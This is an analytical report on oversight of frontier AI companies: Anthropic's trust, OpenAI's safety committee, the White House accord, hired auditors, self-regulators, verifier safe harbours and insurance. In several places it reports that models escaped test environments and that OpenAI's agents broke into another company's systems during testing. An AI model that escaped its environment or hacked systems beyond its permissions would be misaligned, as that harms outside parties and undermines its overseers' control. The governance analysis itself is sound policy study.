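Anthropic's trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, but it cannot halt a release. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public sale of shares, describes the special share, called Class T, that gives the trust its power over the board. The share carries no right to profits and no vote on other shareholder matters.

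Anthropic phased in the trust's power to choose directors. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026.

Anthropic also states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Yet when Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Both statements can be true only if the directors are willing to provide that check.

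If Anthropic's managers planned to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees might not find out in time. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, they receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but an ordinary model release may not be one of them. If they did find out, they could advise the board to stop the release. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace enough of them to change the vote, but the model might already be on sale by then. The trust is therefore much better suited to correcting a pattern of bad decisions than to stopping a single one.

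Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to consider profit when deciding questions of safety. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this gives Anthropic wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. A director chosen by the trust could approve a profitable but risky release without breaking the duty to balance these interests.

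Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. The trustees are Bernanke; Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, whereas OpenAI's committee has two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, though a body that chooses directors may need good judges of character more than it needs engineers.

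Anthropic says that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with it. How much influence this gives the company is not public. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it gave trustees one-year terms. Short terms are less of a weakness here than on most boards because the other trustees, not managers, decide on renewal.

### Who can overrule the trust

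In 2023, the trust's rules could be amended in three ways, according to lawyers writing in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could do the same until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the rules without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. The lawyers called this third route a kind of failsafe against the trustees.

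The 2026 filing gives most shareholders much less influence. The seven co-founders will jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, enough to outvote all ordinary shareholders combined. They will also normally fill the board seats that the trust does not control. On a board of seven, for example, the trust would choose at least four directors and the founders would choose the rest.

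Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the founders' control could end. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control and would then be the most powerful voter in the company.

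Until then, the founders can probably overrule the trust if enough others support them. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule it together. Employees other than the founders will receive Class E shares, which carry a vote only on limited matters.

This protects the trust mainly from outside investors. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, and public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so none of them could remove the trustees for putting safety ahead of profit. But a safety board's main job is to restrain managers, and two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company. The founders would need employees' support to remove the trustees, which is a real obstacle because many employees joined for Anthropic's emphasis on safety. Employees also own shares, though, and might side with the founders if the trustees threatened to delay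 a model that the company's value depended on.

### The charge that the trust is opaque

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised Anthropic for pointing to the trust as a protection without publishing its details. The essay argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

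The complaint about secrecy is weaker now that investors can read in the filing how the voting power will be divided, who the trustees are, when the founders' control ends and what the trustees may not do. The complaint about power partly survives, because a group of insiders can still overrule the trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed the filing a week later, on 2 November.

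The disclosed rules also don't show how the trustees use them, and the trustees publish no regular account of their advice or of how managers responded. There seems to be no publicly known case of the trust removing a director, appointing one over management's objections or opposing a release. Managers openly welcomed the best-known appointments, including Narasimhan's. The trustees and managers may agree on what makes a good director, or the trustees may propose only people the managers like.

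The table compares the main powers of both bodies.

| Power | When the body can use it | Information that comes with it | Who can change or get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's committee can halt a release | Even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds | Briefings by managers; the chair receives what the company's directors receive | The nonprofit's board, after notifying California |
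| OpenAI's committee can approve or reject actions on safety and security | Not public | Staff and research the nonprofit reasonably needs | Not public |
| Anthropic's trust can elect and remove most directors | No particular event required | Notice of some major changes, under the 2023 terms | Founders and employees acting together |
| Anthropic's trust can advise the board and managers | At any time | Not public | Directors and managers, who can decline the advice |

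### Reading an unused veto

A record of approving every release does little to show whether a committee defers to managers or has taught them what not to propose. Suppose a strict committee rejects 5% of the releases it sees, because managers have learnt its standards and fix most problems beforehand. It would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of approving twenty releases in a row, while a committee that always defers would approve all twenty.

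If a strict and a deferential committee seemed equally likely at first, twenty approvals raise the probability of a deferential one to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.36), or about 74%. That is some evidence of deference, but it leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that the committee is strict. The trust is even harder to judge by its record, because it elects only a few directors and those directors have been a majority of the board for less than a year.

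Charters and contracts can't resolve this because they would be identical in both cases. The most useful evidence would be minutes or emails showing that managers dropped a plan because they expected a refusal. Companies seldom publish such records voluntarily. Kolter described the committee's delays because he was testifying in a lawsuit, and California's case against OpenAI may reveal more about the committee than its governing documents do.

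### What the law lets directors shift

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on advice that they reasonably believe is within an adviser's expertise, if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. It also protects directors who rely on a committee of the board, so if OpenAI's safety committee approves a release, the other directors can rely on its judgement in much the same way.

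Suppose shareholders sue the directors of the medicines company after the overdose. If the five advisers had approved the dose tests and the directors had relied on that approval, the directors would have a good defence. If the advisers had asked for two more months of testing and the directors had launched anyway, the defence would fail because the directors had not relied on the advice. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed other ways for directors to lose this protection. One is overlooking a problem so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised.

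Directors also have a duty to monitor, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore that system's warnings. A breach is hard to prove, but shareholders have had more success in cases about safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Boeing's directors later settled a similar lawsuit over two crashes of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million.

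These cases give directors a legal reason to create a safety committee, even one that achieves little. A committee that meets on a schedule and writes reports is evidence that the board tried to monitor the risk. But the reports can also be used against the directors. Once a committee has warned them that agents are escaping from their test environments, for example, they cannot plausibly claim ignorance after the next escape.

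All these protections concern claims that directors failed the company or its shareholders. A person injured by a product can sue the company itself, and section 141(e) gives the company no defence. In a negligence claim, the company can present a review by outside experts as evidence that it took reasonable care, though a jury may still find that care inadequate. In a strict product liability claim for a manufacturing defect, the company's care is no defence. Courts are still deciding when an AI system counts as a product. If the company ignored its advisers' warning, the victim may also win punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

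Companies usually promise to cover their directors' legal costs, so they pay for the outsiders' mistakes as well as their own. A company could in theory shift this cost by making its advisers promise to repay any damages, but few experts would join a panel on those terms.

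## Hired auditors and industry-run standards bodies

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust each oversee a single company and get much of their information from its managers. In 2026, AI companies and legislators turned to reviewers who could work with several companies, such as auditors, evaluators and a planned industry regulator. A reviewer with many clients depends less on any one of them, which should make it easier to report bad news. But a company can still influence a reviewer that it chooses, pays and can dismiss.

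### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. The accord therefore covers unintended hacking as well as more familiar dangers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

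- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

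Each company hires its own auditor. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). A company could hire an excellent auditor and ask it to examine only the controls that work best.

On paper, the accord does not shift blame to the auditors. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). But it may help the government avoid blame. After a series of alarming AI incidents, officials could point to the accord instead of regulating the companies. President Trump called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility,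 according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In Hood's terms, this is an agency strategy, because it leaves the companies to answer for the next accident. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

It is also unclear how much the accord will change. Deutscher points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024. The best evidence of the accord's influence would be a company adding a control it had not planned, or an auditor finding a serious fault that managers then fixed.

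The accord originally had no deadlines. A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It met the companies on 3 December to agree on some dates. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to hold their board reviews by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

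In early December all of these deadlines were still ahead, and The Jerusalem Post names no auditor and mentions no penalty for missing a date. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore sign a contract on 31 December and hold its board review in January, months before the auditor reports. The auditor might also have to start work before the company has written the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

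### How pollution auditors behaved in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required many factories to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The regulator approved the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether auditors would report more honestly if this arrangement changed.

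They worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years. A random draw left 240 factories in the usual system and put 233 in a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. It was high enough to cover real measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent team returned to some factories and repeated the measurements.
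- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched these repeated measurements.

Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

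Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the false reports came more from the auditors' incentives than from their character or skill. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings varied), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

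Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the factory, and the repeated measurements made lies easier to catch. A company that copied only the central fund could not expect the same results.

Auditing an AI model is also harder than measuring smoke. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers, so a wrong report is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it would be for smoke. A second evaluator could rerun some of the first one's tests without knowing the results, which would be the closest equivalent to a repeated measurement. That would work well for hacking tests with a clear score but less well for broad judgements about safety.

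Random assignment requires several capable auditors, which AI companies do not yet have. The policy writer Anton Leicht considers METR, an independent research organisation, the closest to being able to both investigate incidents and work inside a company. He thinks Apollo Research is catching up, while a few others have narrower specialities. But payment could already be centralised, with the six companies paying into a common fund that somebody else uses to hire their auditors.

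A more modest change would be to let the independent board committee choose the auditor. US law has required listed companies to do this for financial audits since 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other firms. The committee would still belong to the company, but the managers whose work the auditor examines could no longer replace the auditor themselves.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

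METR relies mainly on donations, and its policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has less financial incentive than Gujarat's auditors to please the companies it evaluates. But it depends on those companies for access to unreleased models, internal data and staff, and a company that dislikes one review can refuse to cooperate with the next.

That dependence can limit what an evaluator learns. Leicht complains that after the Hugging Face break-in, evaluators had only six days to investigate and then had to tell the public what they had not been allowed to do. He thinks companies are more likely to capture evaluators while evaluation is voluntary. If the government made evaluation compulsory, an evaluator could criticise a company without fear of losing access.

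METR's November 2026 reviews of Anthropic show the value and limits of voluntary access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

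An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would be unlikely to publish that criticism. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their research. That is plausible, because such methods are valuable to competitors, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. METR at least told them that evidence was missing, which the medicines company's advisers could not do under their confidentiality agreement. It would be better still if a government body or a second evaluator could read the full version and judge whether each redaction was necessary.

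On 10 November, five days after METR published its main assessment, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not show that it did. Anthropic said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and expectations about future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a legal reason to tell investors about important risks. A draft of the filing from before METR's review would be much better evidence of whether METR changed anything.

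### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who know where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

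The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job.

These accounts overlap, since OpenAI may have authorised Korbak to speak to METR but objected to something he shared or how he shared it. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, even from an evaluator it has invited in. But a vague rule about sensitive information would also let managers punish an employee for telling the evaluator something damaging. Outsiders would need the messages and the investigation's findings to tell which happened.

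Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. The rule that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches it could add to this caution, because an employee who suspects that managers are hiding something will be reluctant to say so in front of them. OpenAI could reduce this reluctance by stating in writing what employees may tell evaluators in private and promising not to punish them for it.

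### What FINRA has that a voluntary copy would lack

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers (AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, so the companies would influence who could audit them.

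Stan adds that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. They now hope to launch the body on their own by early 2027. How it would enforce its standards is still undecided.

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members, but its power comes from federal law. Almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the public must belong to it. FINRA can inspect a member's records, fine the firm, and suspend or bar its brokers. It can also expel a firm, which effectively puts it out of business.

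The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA closely. FINRA needs the SEC's approval for most new rules, and a broker punished by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board also has more members from outside the industry than from inside it. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned that a private body would otherwise use government power without enough government control.

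A voluntary standards body would have much less power over its members than one that companies must join by law. Suppose a company that sells a medicines AI joins a voluntary body, which then orders it to withdraw an update that fails a dose test. The company could resign and keep selling the update. It might lose some customers who trusted the membership badge, but no law would stop it from trading.

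A voluntary body also has no power over companies that never join. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the White House accord, and Chinese developers would have little reason to accept a standard that three American rivals had written. If strict rules delay only the members' products, the members will be under pressure to weaken the rules.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. Competitors who agree to hold back products may be accused of restricting competition, even if they say they did it for safety. US courts have protected self-regulators in the securities industry from many antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. AI companies would have no comparable protection unless Congress or the courts created it.

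Contracts could make up for some of this. Each member could deposit, say, $500 million with a neutral trustee and lose it if an arbitrator found that the member had broken the rules. A member that left the body would not get its deposit back. Such a contract would be a much more credible commitment than a promise to follow the standards, though a company might still accept losing $500 million to release a very profitable model early.

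The nuclear industry offers a more encouraging precedent. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect and rate plants. Membership is formally voluntary, but the industry's main property insurer requires it, and the federal regulator can shut down a dangerous plant. Operators therefore have good reasons to cooperate even when they disagree with the inspectors.

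Leicht reports that many observers expect an AI industry self-regulator either not to happen or to be fairly ineffective, partly because members less concerned about safety could water down its rules. He still thinks one could be useful if the government guided it and suitable outside evaluators did the audits.

### Certificates that protect companies in court

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it has met a stated condition, such as obtaining a certificate from an approved verifier. A safety board does not give a company this protection. California's SB 813 would have created a safe harbour for developers that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general.

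A certificate can change the company's decision to launch. In the earlier model, the company would cancel a launch that exposed it to 20 in damages and 40 in blame, because the launch was worth 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2. Suppose a certificate costs 1 and removes the damages. The launch is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 1, so the company goes ahead, even though the product is no safer than before.

A strict verifier could make the product safer. If it insisted on changes that halved the risk, the launch would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 5 before subtracting the cost of the changes. The company would prefer the strict verifier to a lenient one as long as the changes cost less than 4. But without a safe harbour, halving the risk would save the company 0.1 × 60 = 6, so it would pay up to 6 for the same changes. The safe harbour therefore weakens the company's reason to invest in safety, and the verifier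 has to compensate for this.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, reports that California's SB 813 failed in this year's session. Leicht, however, counts California among the states that have adopted the verifier model. Both could be right if the state passed a separate measure, but SB 813's safe harbour did not become law.

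Connecticut offers weaker protection. A law it enacted in spring 2026 creates a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court but not protect it completely.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). According to AI Frontiers, the bill, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The essay mentions no protection from lawsuits in return. Hashim and colleagues describe a revised version from late 2026 that sets no binding federal safety standards. They also describe a draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

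| Measure | Effect on liability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Would have protected certified developers | Failed |
| Connecticut's pilot | Certificate helps in court but is not a full shield | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | No safe harbour in AI Frontiers' description | Before Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Would add liability for some harms to third parties | Discussion draft |

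Connecticut's is therefore the only one of these measures that clearly still gives certified companies an advantage in court. Virginia has also asked a state commission to study the verifier model, so more proposals are likely.

### The case for private verifiers, and the insurance alternative

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets". The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a low risk that a model helps anyone make a weapon, and license private firms to work out how to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, favours a similar system, which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation.

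According to AI Frontiers, supporters of private verifiers think legislators understand AI less well than developers do and write rules that soon go out of date. They argue that verifiers would be closer to the technology and could revise their tests more quickly, and that competition might produce better tests. Leicht adds that outside evaluators can recruit more easily than the US government, already have working relationships with safety teams, and would be less intrusive than officials stationed inside a private company.

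The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifier. If one verifier demands two more months of testing and another does not, the medicines company will be tempted to hire the second. Competition could then reward leniency as well as skill. The Gujarat case strongly supports this objection, because auditors there also had state approval and still reported what the factories wanted.

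To withdraw the licences of verifiers that approve dangerous products, the government would have to inspect their work instead of waiting for accidents, which may be too rare to expose a lenient verifier. If such a verifier had five clients, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, there would be about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of ten years passing without any of them having one. Inspecting the work would require some of the expertise that the verifiers were supposed to supply.

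AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that consistently charges too little for dangerous products loses its own capital, whereas a verifier can collect a fee for a bad assessment and suffer only damage to its reputation. In the model, an insurer that covered the 20 in damages would expect to pay out 0.2 × 20 = 4. If changes to the product halved the risk, the expected payout would fall to 2, so the insurer could offer to reduce the premium by up to 2 in exchange for the changes.

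Developers would still choose their insurer, but the insurer would have better incentives. If it ignored risks to win customers, it would have to pay the victims, at least until it ran out of money. Insurers also have reason to want honest tests, even if companies help write them. The startup AIUC, which offers insurance for AI products, released an audit framework last year with advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives from large firms, according to Deutscher.

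Insurance has weaknesses, especially for the largest risks. If an accident could cause $10 billion of harm but the policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the rest. Insurers also set prices partly from past claims, and there are few for advanced AI, so they may charge far too much or refuse to cover catastrophic risks at all. Insurance covers only harms for which the company is liable, so a full safe harbour would remove most of the insurer's interest in making the product safe.

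The table compares the arrangements, using Gujarat as an example of how the same kind of audit can work under different rules.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can end its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the accord | The company | The company | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Both, by agreement | Mainly METR's donors | Either |
| Gujarat auditor, usual system | The factory | The factory | The factory, by hiring another |
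| Gujarat auditor, new system | A random draw | A central fund | Not the factory |
| FINRA | Membership is compulsory | Its members | Congress or the SEC |
| Planned Standards Authority | Its founders | Not settled | Its members, by leaving |
| Licensed verifier | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer or the state |
| Liability insurer | The developer | The developer, through premiums | Either, when the policy ends |

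An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Companies will not be able to cancel their audits after a bad report, but the requirement alone does not stop them from looking for a more lenient auditor the following year. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and under the usual system they still missed most of the factories that broke the particulate limit.

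## Which design features go with real power over decisions

Gujarat's audits were compulsory, but that did not make up for the weak rules around them. The same may be true of safety boards, so the table compares the bodies on seven features.

The last column is marked yes only where there is evidence that the company or government had wanted something else. The table leaves out the auditors under the White House accord because they have not started work.

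| Body | Compulsory referral | Access to information | Binding force | Publication and duty to respond | Control of membership | Protected funding | Who can amend or abolish it | Changed a decision against the company's or government's wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | No | None; never met | None | Report planned | Google | No | Google | No |
| DeepMind Health reviewers | No | Could question staff and hire experts | None | Yearly report; no known duty | DeepMind | No | DeepMind and Google | No clear case |
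| Axon's first ethics board | Promised, then ignored | Good | None | Reports; no known duty | Axon | No | Axon | Briefly: drone paused after resignations |
| OpenAI's Expert Council | No | Briefings | None | Neither | OpenAI | None known | OpenAI | Unclear: adult mode |
| Meta's board: rulings on posts | Users can appeal; the board chooses | Can ask; Meta can refuse | Yes, if lawful | Published; Meta must comply | Board and trustees | Irrevocable trust | Meta, board and trustees together | Yes, on single posts |
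| Meta's board: policy advice | No | Can ask; Meta can refuse | None | Published; reply in 60 days | Board and trustees | Irrevocable trust | Meta, board and trustees together | Yes, on reforms Meta had long resisted |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Not public | Briefings; chair sees directors' papers | Can halt a release | Neither | OpenAI's nonprofit | None known | Nonprofit's board, after notifying California | Probably: two delays, no details |
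| Anthropic's trust | Notice of some major changes | Not public | Elects most directors | Neither | Trustees | Not public | Probably founders and employees together | None known |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Internal data, by agreement | None | Published with redactions | METR | Donors | Either side can end it | None known |
| US drug advisers | Yes, unless the agency explains | Same data as the agency | None | Public votes | The agency | No | Congress and the agency | No: overruled on aducanumab |
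| US reactor safety advisers, since 1957 | Yes | Licence applications | None | Published reports | The regulator | No | Congress; the president can shrink it | Not established |
| US accident investigators | Open their own cases | Can subpoena | None | Published; department replies in 90 days | President and Senate | No | Congress | Unclear: train control took 39 years |
| US vaccine advisers | Yes, under a 2026 ruling | From the agency | Partly, through other laws | Public votes | Health secretary, within limits | No | Congress and the secretary | No |

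Among the company bodies, only Meta's Oversight Board, OpenAI's safety committee and Axon's first board have much claim to real power over decisions, and their formal designs have little in common. None of them is publicly known to have permanently stopped a product that mattered greatly to the company's profits. Meta gave way on posts and procedures, OpenAI waited for a time, and Axon was talking about armed robots again within a year.

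### Referral and the veto

Schuett and colleagues expect boards with binding power to be more effective, but the table only partly supports this. Meta has to obey its board's rulings on posts, but its more important reforms came from recommendations it could have declined. Anthropic's trust has binding power over who directs the company, but there is no known case of the trust using it against managers. The Axon advisers who resigned had no formal power.

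A veto gives a board little power if the company decides which questions the board sees. The number of dangerous decisions a board stops is roughly N × r × d × c, where N is the number of dangerous decisions the company makes, r is the share that reach the board, d is the share of those that the board recognises as dangerous, and c is the share of its objections that the company obeys.

Suppose the medicines company makes ten dangerous decisions over several years, and its panel recognises half of those it sees. If the panel has a veto but managers refer only two of the ten, it stops one (10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1). If the panel can only advise but sees all ten, and managers follow 30% of its objections, it stops 1.5 (10 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.3). The veto is better only if managers refer more than 30% of the dangerous decisions. Because the terms multiply, the panel stops nothing if any of them is zero.

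Several failures fit this pattern. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme without asking its board, and Axon announced a drone for schools that its advisers had never considered. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing, before the safety committee's power to halt a release applied.

Meta's Oversight Board can choose any eligible case, but Meta decides which cases are eligible. The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) exclude Marketplace posts, private messages and everything on WhatsApp "unless reassessed in the future by Meta". Meta also decides whether the law makes a particular case ineligible, but must tell the board why.

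Compulsory referral doesn't guarantee influence either. The US drug regulator consulted its advisers on aducanumab, then approved the drug on an argument it had not asked them to vote on. A good referral rule therefore also has to specify what the board is asked and when. For example, the medicines company could promise to send its panel every update that changes dosing advice at least sixty days before launch, and to ask whether the update is safe enough to release.

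### Getting information and having the staff to use it

Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold or slant information, deliver it late, or bury the important parts in long documents. They suggest that board members build relationships with a few trusted employees. That will be harder at OpenAI if, as Korbak and colleagues fear, their dismissal has left former coworkers afraid to speak. Of the bodies in the table, only the accident investigators can compel an organisation to hand over evidence.

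The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside organisations that test AI systems, proposes more demanding conditions in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators would get the same access as a company's senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy. Evaluators could also report to the company's board promptly and without filtering.

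OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but it has no known staff of its own and depends on what managers choose to tell it. It would depend on them less if evaluators, which have skilled staff but can't halt a release themselves, reported to it directly.

The White House accord partly achieves this by having auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Görgen objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. If a committee ignored its auditor, outsiders might never find out.

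The quality of the audit matters too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. It concludes that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries.

An oversight body also needs enough people to use its access. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews government counterterrorism programmes, including secret ones. According to Just Security, it had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one identified as a technologist, and vacancies had often stopped it from operating. It had produced eight public reports and four follow-up assessments since its creation. A company could meet a demand for full access by giving every file it has to five part-time advisers, but the advisers would still miss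 most of the problems.

### Publication and the evidence it creates

A duty to respond lets outsiders count a company's refusals. In figures from August 2025, the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 46 recommendations that Meta declined and 26 that it omitted or reframed. For another 47, Meta said it had done the work or was already doing it, but published no evidence of this. These 119 recommendations qualify the board's headline adoption rate of 75%. Outsiders could not draw up such a list for OpenAI's safety committee, because the committee does not publish its decisions.

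This also biases the comparison, because a board that publishes its advice will have more documented successes than an equally powerful board that works in private. Outsiders know about the two delays at OpenAI only because Kolter testified about them in a lawsuit. Without his testimony, the committee's entry in the last column would match the trust's. The column therefore partly measures openness, and "none known" is much weaker evidence than "no".

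### Seats, money and the power to abolish

Secure seats, protected funding and limits on abolition seem to explain a body's survival better than its influence on decisions. Google, Axon and DeepMind's parent company could each close or replace their advisers without anyone else's consent, and all three did. Meta cannot do this to its board so easily, because amending the board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board (Oversight Board, 2023). But Meta appoints the trustees, so the three parties are not fully separate.

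The members' seats are more secure than their three-year terms suggest. A member can be removed only for breaking the code of conduct, and only with a two-thirds vote of the other members and the trustees' consent. Under the bylaws, members who have done the work in their contracts are automatically approved for another term. A member who angers Meta therefore has less to fear than a regulator whose minister can quietly let a term expire.

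Funding is a more serious weakness. In May 2026 the board's co-chair Carozza announced that Meta had extended its support through 2028 (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Quartz (2026) reports that the amount was not disclosed and that an earlier commitment was at least $30 million a year over three years. Meta can't take this money back, but according to the bylaws it uses the trust's reports on the board's performance to decide on future funding, so it could punish the board financially from 2029.

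An endowment would free the board from relying on the company to renew its funding. If the board could safely spend 4% of the endowment each year, it would need $750 million to fund a $30 million annual budget indefinitely. That is a lot to spend on an oversight body, but a company that paid it would make a far more credible commitment than one that renews the funding every few years.

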